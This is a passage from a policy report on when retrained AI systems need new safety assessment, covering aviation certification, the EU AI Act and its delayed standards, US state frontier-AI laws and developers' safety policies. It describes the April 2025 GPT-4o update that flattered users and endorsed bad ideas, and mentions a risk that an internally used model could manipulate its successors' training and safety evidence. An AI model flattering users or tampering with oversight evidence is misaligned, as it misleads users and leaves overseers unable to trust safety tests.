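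The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for separate safety methods for learned and learning systems. A manufacturer can test a learned system during design, like other software. Qualifying every version of a learning system is impossible, so the safety argument would have to cover the learning process itself (JDA Solutions' *FAA's ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future* reproduces the definitions). The FAA warns that a learning system may adapt in ways that worsen its performance and weaken its original safety case, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

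The FAA has not permanently ruled out learning systems. It wants to start with lower-risk uses and develop its methods from experience. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI roadmap four years before the FAA, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). EASA's technical guidance has likewise concentrated on models that are frozen at approval.

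### The unfinished aviation standard

Manufacturers still lack an agreed way to show that a learned system is safe. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the US-based SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019, in a document that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The first edition of the standard will cover only models that learned from labelled examples and do not adapt in use, according to the committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It also excludes any function that the hazard analysis assigns to the two strictest development levels, A and B.

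The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers treat this as a single unit with its own requirements. They develop the rest of the aircraft under existing standards, much as Salay and colleagues recommended for cars.

The document is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. The committee plans to cover more kinds of machine learning in a second edition, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A preliminary report on that subject is due in mid-2027.

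### Approving a retrained model

The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A model with new weights is new software, so the manufacturer has to qualify it after retraining. The slides do not describe a shortcut for planned retraining, so the ordinary rules for changing an approved aircraft apply.

American and European aviation authorities divide design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Companies with the right approvals can often handle minor changes themselves, but major changes generally need the authority's approval. Both kinds require a change impact analysis.

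A manufacturer that retrains a model for finding the runway in camera images could therefore face a dispute over what counts as an appreciable effect, similar to the one a carmaker could face after retraining a pedestrian detector.

The machine learning constituent could keep the work manageable. If the retrained model still meets all the requirements at the constituent's boundary, engineers may be able to keep most of the evidence for the rest of the aircraft. They would still have to look for parts that depend on the old model's mistakes, as the lidar check did in the robotaxi example.

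### Why aviation is more cautious, and what it costs

Part of the reason is that aviation would need so much evidence. Authorities' guidance for large aircraft sets a maximum rate for failures of each severity, and these severities broadly correspond to the development levels. The table applies the zero-failure bound to those rates for a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day.

| Severity of failure | Development level | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
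|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 8,200 years |

For ordinary software, aviation authorities rely on a strict development process instead of measured failure rates. The FAA observes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a system, which is hard to do for a learned model. Certification therefore has to depend more on measured performance, and level C is about the highest level that measurements can support. Even at level C, a manufacturer that relied only on flight experience and had to collect it again for each version could retrain only about once a year.

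The retinal classifier is much easier to regulate. Diabetic eye damage is common, so 500 photographs are enough to measure how often the classifier misses it. A mistake affects one patient at a time, and a doctor may still catch it. The FDA can agree to a test in advance because the manufacturer can practically run it on every version, but no such test exists for a failure that may happen once in a billion flight hours.

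Responsibility is another reason for caution. The FAA holds the designer accountable for how a system behaves and insists that AI cannot be responsible. A designer can take responsibility for a model it has tested, but would find that harder if the model had changed itself since the last test.

The caution has drawbacks for safety as well as for business. A frozen model keeps its known weaknesses until the manufacturer completes the approval work for a better one, and it may become less accurate as airports and air traffic change. Without an agreed standard, each company has to develop its own safety methods and negotiate them with the FAA. The agency acknowledges that this uncertainty keeps products off the market, and some of those products might prevent accidents.

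The FAA hopes to learn from experimental aircraft and small drones, where it can accept less assurance than for passenger flights (Urban Air Mobility News). Results from a drone weighing a few kilograms may not apply directly to an airliner's landing system. But drone makers can retrain their models often with little risk to people, and their records could show how frequently a new version is worse than the one it replaced.

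## The EU AI Act and its late standards

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, relies on written standards, most of which are unfinished. It covers too many companies for regulators to negotiate methods with each one, as the FAA can with an aircraft maker that has no agreed standard.

The standards matter most for "high-risk" systems. Where EU law already requires an outside body to assess a product, as with many medical devices, an AI system is high-risk if it is that product or a safety component of it. Systems are also high-risk if their use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Cars and aircraft largely stay under their own laws, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

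### Broad duties and detailed standards

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally its developer, to manage risks, check its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, among other duties. It gives no figure for accuracy. Two private standards organisations, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, provide the technical detail through a joint committee, JTC 21.

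A document from this committee gains legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the Commission's revised request to the two organisations, high-risk systems that conform to a cited standard "are to be presumed" to meet whichever requirements of Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers.

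Providers may ignore the standards, but they must then work out and defend their own way to comply. In most Annex III areas, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements) itself, with or without a standard. For biometric systems, the provider must bring in an outside assessor if there is no standard to apply and the Commission has not written a substitute.

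### When a change creates a new system

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system has gone on sale or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system legally counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

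The new assessment can build on the earlier one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product law. Under the Blue Guide, companies do not have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. But engineers can rarely tell which aspects of a system retraining has left unaffected.

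Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change plans are based on the same idea.

This exception may not cover ordinary retraining, in which engineers train and release a new version, because one of the Act's recitals describes learning systems as ones that adapt automatically. But the definition in Article 3(23) has a similar effect, since it does not count retraining that the provider planned in the initial assessment as a substantial modification. The provider needs a documented plan to rely on either provision.

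### Two retrainings of a hiring system

CERRE's main example is software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it retrains itself every month on the last 12 months of applications. The vendor's documentation allows a new version to replace the current one only if it agrees with experienced recruiters on at least 85% of test applications and shortlists women at a rate at least 90% of the rate for men.

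In June the new version matches the recruiters' decisions on 87% of the test applications. It shortlists 30% of the men and 28% of the women, so the women's rate is 93% of the men's. The vendor planned, assessed and documented this change, so the exception applies and the vendor can put the version into use without a new assessment.

The retailer's HR department then retrains the software on performance reviews and attendance records so that it can also rank existing staff for promotion. The vendor never planned for this data, and promotion is a different purpose from recruitment. The change is very likely a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and therefore responsible for the new assessment. The vendor would normally have to give the retailer information and technical access.

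A planned retraining can still produce results that the plan does not cover. If the July version shortlisted 30% of the men and 24% of the women, the women's rate would be 80% of the men's. That is outside the documented limit, so the software would have to keep running the June version. Without a documented limit, the case would be much harder to judge. CERRE treats routine retraining that shifts performance between demographic groups as ambiguous.

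The weakness is that the vendor sets its own limit. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, but a vendor of hiring software assesses its own system and so in effect approves its own plan. The vendor could have set the ratio at 70%. A national authority can challenge that later, but by then the software may have ranked thousands of people. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment.

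Updates that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. CERRE suggests that the authorities could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it wants routine changes generally to stay outside the regime. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and all three would benefit from that exemption. The exemption is still reasonable if somebody carries out the periodic checks.

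A planned update can also weaken another, unchanged system, as retraining the pedestrian detector did to the robotaxi's lidar check. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's model to estimate surgical risk and another vendor's alarm to monitor patients afterwards. The alarm is more sensitive for patients the model rates as high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a documented plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm now receives scores unlike those in its validation tests and may work less well. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, and CERRE finds no clear answer to who is responsible.

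When a provider uses staged release to try a new version on some of its real users, it is unclear whether it is testing the version or has already deployed a modified system. The Act allows testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, but it requires a registered plan, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved, which a provider could hardly arrange every six weeks.

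The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but its AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026. By then the Commission had published separate draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The best clue to its approach is probably its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in a very similar way. Under that guidance, an update is a substantial modification if it brings new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. A provider that retrained a model would have to look for such risks before it could tell whether the retraining counted.

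### How the standards fell behind

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 30, 2025. Lawmakers had not yet agreed on the Act, so the committee started work on requirements that could still change. The Commission later revised its request to fit the final law.

According to the catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*, CEN and CENELEC's draft standard on logging, JTC 21 should have submitted the draft to the enquiry vote by February 12, 2025. It did so on May 28, 2026, more than 15 months late.

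In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by skipping the formal vote that normally precedes publication if a draft did well in the enquiry. They described this as an exceptional and temporary measure, and said that the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start work on immediately after publication (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). This saves a stage but means publishing texts with known objections unresolved.

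| Subject | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted on July 12, cited on October 14 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, submitted to enquiry in May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, submitted to enquiry in May, with publication forecast for May 30, 2027 |

EN 18286 was the first standard published in support of the Act, but it covers how a provider organises its work and contains no test of whether a particular model is accurate or fair. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité counts 35 JTC 21 documents still under development, and its list of the committee's main publications has no European standard yet on accuracy, data quality or cybersecurity. The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the risk management draft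 is CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would have started the duties only once standards and other guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Annex III systems must now comply from December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, as Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* sets out. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, nine days before the first duties would have applied.

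The new timetable is still tight. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on schedule and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, providers will have about three months to apply it before December 2027.

Slaughter and May also describe an exemption for systems already on the market, which lasts until their design changes significantly. The recitals equate such a change with a substantial modification. This gives companies a reason not to retrain an old model, even when retraining would improve it. A system that predates the duties may also never have had an initial assessment, so it is unclear how a company could show that it had planned a retraining in one.

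### Should the law wait for its standards?

Supporters of the postponement argue that a law should not bind companies before anyone can tell them how to comply. Without a standard, a vendor must guess what level of accuracy an authority will find appropriate, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. A wrong guess that a large company can afford may be too expensive for a small one. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to judge creditworthiness, welcomed the delay.

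Some critics of the Act think the delay does not address its main problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time." If that is right, the same complaints will return in late 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

Opponents of the postponement object that it rewards delay. Companies that must follow the standards also help write them, so if late standards mean late duties, those companies gain by working slowly. Nobody has shown that any of them deliberately worked slowly. Meanwhile, people who are turned down for a job or a loan by software must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, during which a vendor that retrains every six weeks will release about 11 versions. The standards are also voluntary, and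 the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

The argument for waiting is strong for accuracy and bias, where a provider can work in good faith and still not know whether it has done enough. It is weaker for logging and human oversight, since a company can keep records and appoint someone to review decisions without a European standard. Lawmakers could have started these simpler duties on time, but they postponed the whole set. The fixed dates were still better than the Commission's proposal, under which slow work on the standards would have delayed the duties automatically. But companies have seen the dates move once and may expect them to move again.

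### Who decides what is fair

Critics also object to letting the committee's engineers, whose employers sell hiring systems, decide how much worse such a system may treat one group than another, which is a question about rights. Most charities, unlike companies, lack the time and money to take part.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has received a complaint on this subject. The complainant, who was preparing a report on AI standards, had asked the Commission in early 2025 about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

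CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry is open to all stakeholders. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). As a further safeguard, the Commission reviews a standard before citing it and can refuse one that falls short of the law.

These checks are real, but skipping the formal vote weakens the first. A charity could point out in the enquiry that a test for bias misses disabled applicants, and the committee could agree, yet the published standard would still contain the faulty test until the next version. The Commission is also short of time and would find it awkward to reject a standard that companies have been waiting for since 2025. It would be cleaner if lawmakers or the Commission decided how much unequal treatment is acceptable and the committee decided how to measure it.

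### When a cited standard is revised

The presumption of compliance applies to the particular edition of a standard that the Commission cites, such as EN 18286:2026. A new edition from CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. Until then, a provider that follows the old edition keeps the presumption, even if CEN and CENELEC revised it to fix a known weakness. A provider that switches to the new edition early has to show for itself that its system complies.

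The Commission usually allows a transition period and then withdraws its reference to the old edition. Providers can then no longer rely on that edition for a new assessment, though withdrawal does not make a system unlawful. If the committee replaced the faulty bias test, a vendor that made a substantial modification after the transition would have to use the new test or justify another. But a vendor that kept to its documented retraining plan would need no new assessment, so it could go on sending existing customers updates that had passed only the old test.

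If new editions took legal effect automatically, a private committee could change what the law requires in practice without any public authority agreeing. The citation procedure prevents this, but it makes slow standards slower. The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standards, and *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists "limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software" among the 2012 system's problems. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the replacement. JTC 21 will probably need the citation procedure again soon, because it has promised to start on the second edition of any fast-tracked standard as soon as it publishes the first.

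## Frontier AI models and the changes that require a new assessment

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. No authority certifies them, so a developer can retrain one without checking whether the new version still matches an approved design. But laws, an EU code of practice and developers' own safety policies require the developer to reassess the model or publish a new report on it after certain changes.

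### Changes that count in law

In the EU, the AI Act's concept of substantial modification applies to high-risk systems, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead. Under the Code, a developer writes a Model Report explaining why the model's "systemic" risks, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack, are acceptable. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting them "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses that raise the risk, and a serious incident.

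OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Like the comparison with an existing system in European rail law, the last exemption works only if someone knows how the model differs from the one it is compared with.

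The European Commission's guidelines (2025) cover companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third as much compute (the number of calculations) as the original model's training. If the original took 6 × 10^25 calculations, a bank that fine-tuned it with 10^22 would use one six-thousandth of that, far below the limit. Even if the bank exceeded the limit, it would have to document only its modification, as the Commission explains elsewhere.

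Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that the criterion never applies to the original developer, because all of its later changes belong to the same model's lifecycle. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, since a customer can train many models to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

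American state laws use vaguer words. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires any developer "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), to publish a transparency report. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. Each of these companies therefore sets its own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report, though outsiders can at least compare those criteria with what the company does.

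New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 that closely follows the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the same trigger as in California (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The trigger is vague, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the law (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), so it could specify which modifications are substantial.

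Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, with the same trigger for a transparency report (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An audit could therefore reveal that a company ignored its own definition of a substantial modification. But the auditor does not reassess each model, and a developer that released a new version every six weeks would release eight or nine between audits.

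### Changes that count under company policies

From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment of the company's Claude models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, has no such thresholds. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months, independent of individual releases. If a new version came out every six weeks, each report would cover two to four new versions.

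Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. System cards, the documents that accompany a release, count as public analyses, so each new card can raise the baseline, and a series of small gains might never trigger the separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this drift, much as a fixed minimum score stopped the retinal classifier from getting a little worse with each update.

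The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also focus mainly on capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which predates its framework for the EU Code and remains in use alongside it, covers new frontier models and unexpectedly capable updates. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another if a later version has significant new capabilities or performs materially better.

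| Text | Change that triggers it | What the developer then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | The basis for accepting the risks is "materially undermined" | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report |
| Commission guidelines | Another company modifies the model with over a third of its original training compute | The modifying company documents the modification |
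| California SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Publish a transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same, with a yearly audit of large developers from 2028 |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | A released model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Publish an analysis of its risks |
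| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Test it against the framework's thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Significant new capabilities or materially better performance | Carry out another risk assessment |

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

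OpenAI had tested the update with automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by experienced staff, and a trial with a small share of users, according to an account it published on May 2. The automated results looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

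The company thought the problem was partly caused by a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, and the new signal weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. This also helps explain why the user trial didn't reveal the problem. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, which is close to what the new signal had trained the model to achieve, so it also favored flattery.

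Few of the rules in the table existed in their present form in April 2025. If they all had, the update would not have met any of the three company triggers, because it made GPT-4o more flattering but not significantly more capable. The Commission's compute criterion would not have applied either, because OpenAI was modifying its own model.

The EU Code covers "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI's framework defines as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. A model that tells someone their business plan is brilliant hardly fits that definition. The framework allows lighter tests when the company releases an updated model, but these are meant to help it decide whether systemic risks need more attention, so they would probably not have covered flattery either. If the update had caused serious harm, that might have triggered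 a new report afterwards.

The three state laws come closest, because a model can be substantially modified without becoming more capable. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so it is unclear whether the model would have passed the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI also did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It therefore probably would not have declared a substantial modification. If it had, it would have published a report about catastrophic risks and could have released the update the same day. The Illinois auditor might not have started work until months after OpenAI withdrew the update.

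These rules can't fairly be blamed for missing flattery, because they were written to address mass deaths and attacks on critical systems. A trigger broad enough to catch flattery might also catch almost every update. But another small change in training could just as easily make a model more likely to help with a weapon, or less likely to tell its developer about a mistake, without changing its capability scores. A trigger based only on greater capability would miss that too. After the incident, OpenAI said it would test for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

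### Rulebooks that change as fast as the models

The committee behind ISO 26262 has left the standard's software part unchanged for eight years, while frontier developers have the opposite problem of policies that change often. Anthropic lists two revisions of its policy in 2025, on March 31 and May 14, and five in 2026, on February 24, April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8. The 2026 revisions were on average less than five weeks apart, making them more frequent than the six-weekly model updates this report uses as an example. The July version was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

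OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, and added the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025. Several of these changes came near the date of a major release.

| Revision | Date | A major release near it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, second version | February 4, 2025 | Gemini 2.0, made generally available the next day |
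| OpenAI, second Preparedness Framework | April 15, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, the next day |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| Google DeepMind, third version | September 22, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, eight weeks later |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 19 days earlier |

The dates alone are weak evidence that a company changed its rules to suit a model, because these companies release models so often that almost any rule change falls close to a release. The content of the change matters more than its timing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that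 the few employees able to steal one did not change the risk much. The argument is plausible, but would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

### Learning or loosening

The argument for frequent revision is that early rules were based on guesses. The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. A standards committee might have needed years to correct such mistakes.

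A critic could describe the same episode as a company missing a deadline and then doubling the time allowed. Both descriptions are accurate. But Anthropic itself reported the lapse, and not every revision has weakened the policy. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to require outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

The largest change, which is harder to defend as a correction, came in Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.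 According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument may be right, but the public can rely much less on a promise that depends on what competitors do. The current policy still includes some promises of this kind. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development or deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

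OpenAI made a similar move in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under its new framework, it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on a discussion forum, describes the new text as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it gives little detail on how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

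The same revision removed manipulation from the main risk categories in OpenAI's framework and left it to the terms of service and monitoring. Ten days later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The old category would probably not have caught this, since persuading voters is different from pleasing users. In May 2026, OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which was written partly to satisfy the EU Code. OpenAI calls its approach to the subject exploratory.

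Changes deserve the most suspicion when a company redefines a threshold that its models are approaching. The best test case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company revised in April 2026 and again on July 8. Under the July text, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case progress might just continue at the same rate. The definition also affects oversight because, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review, the policy requires one only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the threshold.

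METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, did review the next report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only Anthropic's own conclusion would not have known about the disagreement over the threshold.

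State law does little to stop a company from loosening its rules, because the company still chooses the new rules and an auditor would then measure it against them. A large developer in Illinois will have to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. The duty to have a framework begins on January 1, 2028, the same day as the audit requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI already promises to publish material changes within 30 days.

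### Models used before release

A frontier model can do damage before its release, because its developer's staff use it, often to write code and run experiments. Anthropic warns in its policy that such a model could manipulate how its successors are trained, and even the evidence used to judge whether they are safe. If that happened, the retrained model's safety tests could not be trusted either.

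The state laws' main trigger applies when a developer deploys a model to others, so it does not cover internal use. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it governs the use of frontier models inside the company, and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use (Latham & Watkins). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

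Under Anthropic's more specific trigger, the company will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has analysed publicly. Its regular Risk Reports must also cover such models and, at a minimum, any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on reviewing models before they enter internal use. The weakness is that the policy sets no deadline for the determination that starts the 30 days, so a model could be in use for weeks before the public learned anything.

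OpenAI has shown that a trigger can work before release. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it had concluded the night before, from internal tests of its upcoming model Astra, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra was a clear jump in capability, which is the kind of change these frameworks detect best.

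On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects the public from misuse of the new models, but pausing releases doesn't by itself stop a company from using or retraining models internally. Outsiders would need access inside the company to check for that. Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", who get access similar to an employee's, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

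### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments over a law. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

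On December 3, the White House set deadlines for the accord, saying that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Bringing in auditors this soon improves on Illinois, which does not require them until 2028. But for at least the first month the auditors may have no common standard, and would have to use each company's own policy, including its definition of a significant change. The January standards could supply a shared definition, but if they cover only how a company organises its controls, each developer will still decide for itself when a retrained model needs a new assessment.

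## Whether product-safety methods carry over to frontier AI

If developers should not be the only ones deciding when a retrained model needs a new assessment, they need a method that someone else can check. Regulators and engineers already use four such methods for other products.

| Method | Where it is in use | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A safety case updated from field indicators | Driverless cars, under UL 4600 | Measurements from use that show when a claim has failed |
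| Changes authorised in advance | American medical devices | A list of changes, and tests that can tell a safe one from an unsafe one |
| An audit of the company's processes | UN rules on vehicle software updates | Requirements for the processes, and auditors able to judge them |
| A fixed version, reassessed after each change | Aircraft | An exact record of the version, and tests cheap enough to repeat |

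### Safety cases that follow the model

In December 2024, Carlan and co-authors made what seems to be the first full proposal for dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps revising as the model, its uses and the evidence change.

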